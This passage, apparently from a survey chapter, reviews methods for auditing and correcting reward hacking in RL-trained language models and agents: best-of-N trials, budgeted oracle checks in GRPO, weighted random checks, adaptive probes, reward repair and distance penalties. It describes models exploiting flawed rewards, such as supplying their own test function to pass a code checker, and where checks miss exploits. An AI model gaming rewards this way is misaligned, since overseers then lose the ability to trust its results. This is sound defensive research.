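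Best-of-N selection is an easier test because it needs no training. Suppose the developer draws 64 answers to each of 500 prompts and sends only the highest-scoring answer to each prompt to the oracle. This searches 32,000 answers with 500 oracle calls. If an exploit appears once in 10,000 draws and outscores every ordinary answer, the probability that it reaches the oracle is 1 − 0.9999^32,000 ≈ 96%. The method works less well when an exploit only ties with correct answers, and it will usually miss an exploit that appears once in ten million draws.

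With either kind of trial, a clean result applies only to the policy the developer tested. A longer run, a weaker penalty or a different starting model may still produce a policy that exploits the reward.

### Comparing two trained policies

Lamparth and colleagues turn this approach into a test for corrections to a reward model. Their Theorem 3.9 showed that scores on a fixed audit set cannot always distinguish a helpful correction from a harmful one. Theorem 3.10 shows what additional data is enough to distinguish them. The auditor needs outputs from two policies with the same starting model and β, one optimised for the original reward and one for the corrected reward. The auditor also needs the true reward of those outputs and a list of side features that should not affect the reward, such as length or a confident tone.

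To determine the outcome, the auditor then computes how much the two policies differ in average true reward and in the average of each side feature except the one the correction targets.

| Change in true reward | No other side feature changes | Another side feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Improvement with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
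| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by these averages, which the auditor now has the data to compute. With a finite sample, the auditor must also decide how large a difference has to be to count as a change.

The test's main limit is that it covers only the features the auditor chose to measure. An auditor who tracks length, confidence and flattery will not notice that a correction has made answers more repetitive. Lamparth and colleagues therefore say that even a good result certifies only "no substitution within the measured panel". The test also compares averages, so it misses a change that makes half the answers overconfident and the other half too hesitant. Finally, it assumes the true reward is known, whereas a developer has only an oracle.

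For practical use, Lamparth and colleagues recommend best-of-N selection or a short training run, repeated with at least two starting models from different families. They also recommend reporting how much the correction changes the scale of the reward.

### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a common correction. Reward models often favour long answers, so developers subtract a penalty for length. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 GRPO steps on the reward

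reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and four runs for each value. The table compares the runs without a penalty with those at the strongest penalty.

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Average confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |

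Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked.

The runs with λ = 0 kept the starting model's accuracy and confidence, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage. How it did so is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty redirected optimisation from length to confidence, since hedging adds length and reward models tend to give higher scores to a confident tone. The results fit this account, but confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 0.15. The experiment also does not show that one change caused the other. Shorter answers may have lowered accuracy by leaving a small model less room to recall the relevant facts.

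The researchers also retested two published corrections for length bias on five reward models, using best-of-N selection. One correction cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. But this figure pools answers to different prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now gave higher scores to shorter answers, and for three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. The accuracy of the selected answers on school mathematics fell by 3.6 percentage points for one reward model.

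Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to establish a successful correction. In five of them, true reward fell in at least one setting, although for two of the five this appeared only in the retest. Another 12 measured an improvement on the trained policy but did not track a stated list of side features. Their corrections may well have helped, perhaps with side effects that nobody looked for. The other 13 did not measure the change in true reward on a trained policy, so the survey leaves open whether their corrections worked.

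### Choosing which outputs to check during training

A test at the end of training finds an exploit only after the developer has paid for the run. The developer can instead call the oracle during training and change the reward of any exploit it catches. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* studies how to do this in GRPO when the oracle can check only some of the outputs that pass the proxy.

One of its two environments uses LeetCode programming problems. A program that passes the proxy's check gets a reward of 3.5, and one that compiles but fails gets 0.5. The proxy is flawed because it will run a test function that the model supplies. The oracle runs the problem's real tests.

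The reward assigned to a caught exploit matters more than it might seem. For example, a group of 16 programs might contain one exploit and 15 programs that fail.

| Reward for the exploit | Its advantage | Advantage of each failed program |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5, if the oracle does not check it | +2.81 | −0.19 |
| 0.5, the same as a failure | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5, the "reflected" penalty | −2.81 | +0.19 |

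Treating the exploit as an ordinary failure makes all 16 rewards in the group equal, so the model learns nothing from them. The reflected penalty is as far below the failure reward as the pass reward is above it, so it exactly reverses the update that the pass reward would produce.

It also matters which outputs are checked. If 12 of the 16 programs pass, an unchecked exploit has an advantage of only 0.75, because it is closer to the group's average. The LeetCode runs also divide advantages by the group's spread, which widens the difference to 3.75 against 0.56. An oracle call is therefore most useful in a group with few passes. The paper's method checks whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes, until it has checked a fixed share of all passing outputs. The paper proves that this order minimises the total advantage left on exploits, among methods that choose whole groups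 by their number of passes and use a fixed penalty. The proof assumes that a check is worth no more in groups with more passes.

Each run below lasted 40 steps and started from a 4-billion-parameter model that already used the exploit in 24% of its outputs. The methods in the second to fourth rows could check a third of the passing outputs.

| Outputs the oracle checks | Reward for a caught exploit | Share of exploits in the last ten steps |
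|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53% |
| Single outputs at random | −2.5 | 46–56% |
| Whole groups at random | −2.5 | 36–52% |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | −2.5 | near 0% |
| The eight groups with the fewest passes | 0.5 | 46% |
| The eight groups with the fewest passes | −2.5 | 0.04% |
| Every passing output | 0.5 | 1–21% |

Checking the groups with the fewest passes first also took about half as many oracle calls as checking random groups, because the budget is a share of all passing outputs and exploits soon stopped adding to that total. The method still worked when the oracle checked 20% of passing outputs, but at 10% the exploit persisted in 40–45% of outputs. In a single run at 10%, multiplying the corrections by 3.1 removed the exploit.

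This method is for steering training, not for measuring how common exploits are. In the first five steps, 55–63% of the outputs it checked were exploits, compared with 44–46% when groups were chosen at random, so the first figure would overestimate the rate among all passing outputs. The method also depends on exploits being common in groups with few passes. In runs where a caught exploit earned a reward of 0.5, the exploit spread until over 80% of its uses were in groups with at least 12 passes. Checking the groups with the fewest passes then found no more exploits than checking random ones.

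The experiments cover two environments and models of up to 4 billion parameters, and every experiment began after the exploit had emerged. The oracle was also easy to run and reliable in both environments. According to the paper, an oracle with blind spots of its own would push the policy towards them.

### Random checks with a correction

Checking outputs at random can also work if the reward makes up for the outputs that the oracle did not check. The usual formula is

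reward = proxy + V × (oracle − proxy) / p

where p is the probability of checking an output, and V is 1 if the oracle checked it and 0 otherwise. Suppose the proxy gives an exploit 0.9, the oracle would give it 0, and p is 5%. The exploit earns 0.9 when nobody checks it and 0.9 − 0.9/0.05 = −17.1 when the oracle does. Its average reward is 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 17.1 = 0, exactly the oracle's score. If the developer simply replaced the proxy with the oracle's score on checked outputs, the average would be 0.855, and the exploit would remain attractive.

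*Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) tested this on a half-billion-parameter language model that solves short arithmetic problems. Each prompt includes a classmate's suggested answer, which is right 30% of the time. Half of the proxy is a learned estimate of whether the model's answer is correct, and the other half rewards copying the suggestion. The oracle is a program that checks the arithmetic. The table gives average final accuracy over three runs, each with 25,600 training answers.

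| Training reward | Oracle checks during training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy only | 0 | 0.318 |
| Proxy with a KL penalty ten times as strong | 0 | 0.798 |
| Oracle's score simply replaces the proxy on 5% of answers | 1,242 | 0.320 |
| The same on 20% of answers | 5,145 | 0.448 |
| Checked answers only, weighted by 1/p | 1,288 | 0.975 |
| Corrected proxy | 1,288 | 0.981 |
| Oracle only | 25,600 | 0.982 |

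Accuracy was about 0.82 before training. By the end of training on the proxy alone, the model copied the suggestion 99.7% of the time. Training on the corrected proxy matched training on the oracle alone, using about a twentieth as many checks. This version also recalibrated the proxy using earlier checks, and checked more often where the proxy seemed less accurate.

The count of 1,288 leaves out the 4,096 checked answers that Wang used to build the proxy's estimate of correctness. Including them brings the total to 5,384, about a fifth of the number needed to check everything. The method in the fifth row doesn't need those extra checks because it gives unchecked answers a reward of zero, and it reached nearly the same final accuracy. The extra checks mainly made learning faster. Accuracy averaged over the whole run was 0.949 with the corrected proxy and 0.901 without it.

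*Audit Where Hacks Pay* found a larger loss from random checks. In Countdown-Code, where a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, an exploit receives a reward of 1.2, and the intended reward for a caught exploit was −0.8. With a 28% chance of a check, the formula gives a caught exploit 1.2 − 2/0.28 ≈ −5.9. This suppressed the exploit, but accuracy on new problems ended 6 to 12 percentage points lower than with selective checking, where the oracle checked the groups with the fewest passes. A second random method, which corrected the advantages of whole groups, lost 8 to 11.5 points. Checking every passing output, which the second method approximates on average, came within about two points of selective checking. The loss therefore came from the randomness of the corrections and from which groups were checked, not from the intended reward.

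The two studies differ in task, model and training method, so they do not show when random checks are good enough. Wang's task was easy for the model from the start, and the researcher had planted an exploit that the model quickly learned to use often. Random checks take longer to find rarer exploits. With p at 5%, if 1 in 10,000 outputs uses an exploit, the oracle checks such an output about once in every 200,000 outputs. If training makes the exploit more common, the oracle checks such outputs more often, but only after the model has begun to learn the exploit.

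### Sending test runs where the logs are thin

Each test run can be expensive for an agent that drives a car or controls a machine. The developer often already has logs from an older policy, but they may contain little information about situations that only the new policy reaches. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) proposes a way to choose a few extra test runs, or probes, to fill these gaps.

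Let target(s, a) be how often the new policy takes action a in situation s, as a share of all its steps, and let data(s, a) be the same share in the logs and probes combined. The method chooses probes that minimise

mismatch = Σ target(s, a)² / data(s, a)

The mismatch is 1 when the data matches the new policy exactly, and it becomes very large if the new policy often visits situations the data hardly covers. For example, if a new driving policy spends half its time on motorways and half on country roads, but 98% of the logs come from motorways, the mismatch is 0.25/0.98 + 0.25/0.02 ≈ 12.8. More logs of the same kind would not lower it. If probes supply a tenth of the combined data and follow the new policy, the mismatch falls to about 3.9. If all the probes are on country roads instead, it falls to about 2.4.

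A probe can't start in just any situation, since a car has to drive to the country road first. The method therefore estimates from the data how each action leads from one situation to the next, and considers only patterns of visits that some policy could produce. It runs the probes in rounds, usually three, and updates its estimates after each. It then reweights all the recorded rewards to estimate the new policy's average total reward. The table shows the typical (root mean square) error of that estimate.

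| Setting | Logs only | Random probes | Probes that follow the new policy | Adaptive probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid maze, 100 logged runs, 5 probes | 2.97 | 2.91 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Lunar lander game, 1,000 logged runs, 50 probes | 11.0 | 12.7 | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| Simulated driving with real traffic logs, 1,000 logged runs, 50 probes | 0.038 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.011 |

In the maze, where the true value was 3.02, the logs alone were almost useless for estimating it, but five well-chosen probes were enough for a fair estimate. The method's advantage over simply running the new policy shrinks as the number of probes grows. With 200 probes in the maze, both methods had errors below 0.1, and in one of seven driving settings, simply running the new policy did slightly better.

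Li and colleagues estimate a policy's value under whatever reward the data records. If that reward is the flawed proxy, better probes make the estimate more accurate, but the value being estimated is still misleading. To find a blind spot, an auditor could instead record the difference between proxy and oracle at each step and estimate its average, but would need oracle scores for both the old logs and the probes. An average can also hide a rare disaster, and Li and colleagues leave the design of probes for the worst outcomes to future work. The method would be hard to apply to a language model writing free text because it requires the new policy's action probabilities and a manageable set of situations.

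### Repairing the reward from comparisons

Once an audit has found an exploit, a developer usually edits the reward by hand and trains again. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate this loop. They keep the proxy and learn a correction g that they add to it:

repaired reward = proxy + g

In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward. It then pairs runs of that policy with runs of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. A person says which run in each pair is better, and the method fits g to all the comparisons so far.

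In one test task, the policy controls a few automated cars to keep traffic flowing well. The proxy is average speed, and the trained policy raises it by blocking a motorway's on-ramp so no other cars can join. A person prefers the reference run, in which cars merge normally. The method could match this preference by raising the reward for the reference run or by lowering it for the blocked ramp. It penalises corrections to the preferred run, which favours lowering the blocked ramp's reward, because raising the reference run's reward could reward the reference policy's mistakes. It also penalises corrections wherever the proxy already agreed with the person. Both penalties fade over time, in case the proxy is wrong in some other way.

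The paper's Theorem 4.3 guarantees that if the policy stays the same from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The argument has three steps.

1. The person compares every run of the policy with every run of the reference, judges each by its regret (how much its actions fell short of the best possible ones), and makes no mistakes.
2. The repaired reward agrees with every comparison. The policy is optimal for that reward, so its runs have no regret under it, and the reward cannot rank a reference run above them.
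3. The person therefore never preferred a reference run, which means that the policy's true regret is no greater than the reference's.

The policy has to stay the same because the comparisons used in the repair involve the previous round's policy.

These assumptions are strong. People make mistakes, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would judge full runs by regret. In the experiments, a program generated the comparisons from the true total reward and added random errors, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. Two other theorems in the paper bound the total regret during learning by an amount that grows with the square root of the number of rounds. They require the true return to be a linear function of known features, and they cover a version of the method that explores more, which the researchers did not test.

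In experiments, the method matched or outperformed every alternative on four tasks (traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and a small grid world), averaged over three runs. It also outperformed the reference policy on all four. In a further test with a random reference policy, it still matched or beat the alternatives. But a repaired reward's reliability depends on which runs people have compared. When the researchers trained for longer on the repaired insulin reward, performance eventually fell again.

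### Staying near the outputs already checked

A developer can keep the policy close to outputs where the proxy is known to be good, instead of checking which outputs it moves to. *Correlated Proxies* takes this approach. It measures the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward on the behaviour of a trusted base policy, and defines reward hacking as any case where optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy had.

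Its main theorem gives a lower bound on the improvement. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

where χ² is the measure of distance from the base policy used in an earlier section. That section gave a related bound with a factor of r in front of the proxy improvement, but this one can guarantee an improvement in more cases. For example, with r = 0.8 and χ² = 0.04, the square root is 0.12. If the proxy rises by 0.18, the true reward must rise by at least 0.06/0.8 = 0.075. The earlier bound gives only 0.8 × 0.18 − 0.12 = 0.024.

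The training method maximises the expression in brackets, so it subtracts a penalty proportional to √χ² from the proxy reward. The base policy scores zero on this expression, so the best policy scores at least zero and cannot have a lower true reward than the base policy, though it is not guaranteed to have a higher one.

The √χ² penalty differs from the usual KL penalty in two ways. First, it grows much faster for rare outputs. For the exploit that rises to 69%, the KL penalty was 0.57, less than the gain in reward. With the same weight, the √χ² penalty is about 6.9, ten times the gain. Second, it compares the situations the policies reach, not only the actions they choose. In the insulin task, giving slightly less insulin at each step looks like a small change in actions, but over time it moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer,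 the two comparisons are the same.

The table shows true reward after training, where higher is better. Traffic and insulin scores are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL penalty on actions | Proxy, χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
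| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Small grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

How much the χ² penalty limits improvement depends on the base policy. In traffic and insulin dosing, the policy trained with the penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement achieved by training on the true reward. For pandemic restrictions it achieved only 11%, because much better policies exist but behave very differently from the base policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the same four control tasks and found that repairing the reward worked better than this kind of constraint when the base policy was weak.

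The method still needs an oracle. The researchers tried several strengths for each penalty and reported the one with the highest true reward, which a developer could not identify from the proxy. The theorem suggests a strength, but calculating it requires the correlation r, and an estimate of r can miss an exploit. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 on ordinary outputs, and one output in 10,000 is an exploit with a true score of −3 and a proxy score of 100, in standard deviations of the ordinary outputs. The correlation over all outputs is only 0.54. An audit that misses the exploit would give an estimate of about 0.8, and the penalty would be too weak.

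### What each method can reveal

| Method | Oracle calls | Main assumptions | Blind spots it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing trained policies (Lamparth and colleagues) | A sample from each trained policy | The trial resembles the real training run, and the list of side features is complete | Exploits that training favours, and side effects on the list |
| Budgeted audits (*Audit Where Hacks Pay*) | 20–33% of passing outputs in the runs that worked | The oracle is reliable, and many exploits are in groups with few passes | Exploits that the policy uses during training |
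| Random checks with a correction (Wang) | 5% of outputs, plus any setup labels | Every output has a known chance of being checked | Exploits common enough to appear among the checked outputs |
| Adaptive probes (Li and colleagues) | Scores for the old logs and a few new runs | Known action probabilities and a manageable set of situations | Large average errors in situations the logs rarely cover |
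| Reward repair (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) | A batch of comparisons in each round | People's judgements reflect the goal | Exploits used by the policy in each round |
| Staying near a base policy (*Correlated Proxies*) | A sample from the base policy | The measured correlation also accounts for rare outputs | None, but it makes unsampled exploits less attractive |

All six methods address unsampled exploits, but none can reveal a shared omission unless the developer changes the oracle. In the customer-list example, all six would miss the leak even if the oracle scored every output, but any of the first five could detect it if the oracle also checked privacy. Wang proves a related limit for learners that never call the oracle: if two possible worlds look the same without the oracle but reward opposite behaviour, no such learner can be reliable in both.

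The chatbot experiment in *Correlated Proxies* shows that this problem occurs in practice. The experiment used a larger reward model as its "true" reward, but the researchers found that a policy could exploit the larger model too, given enough optimisation, so they left the last cell of the chatbot row empty.
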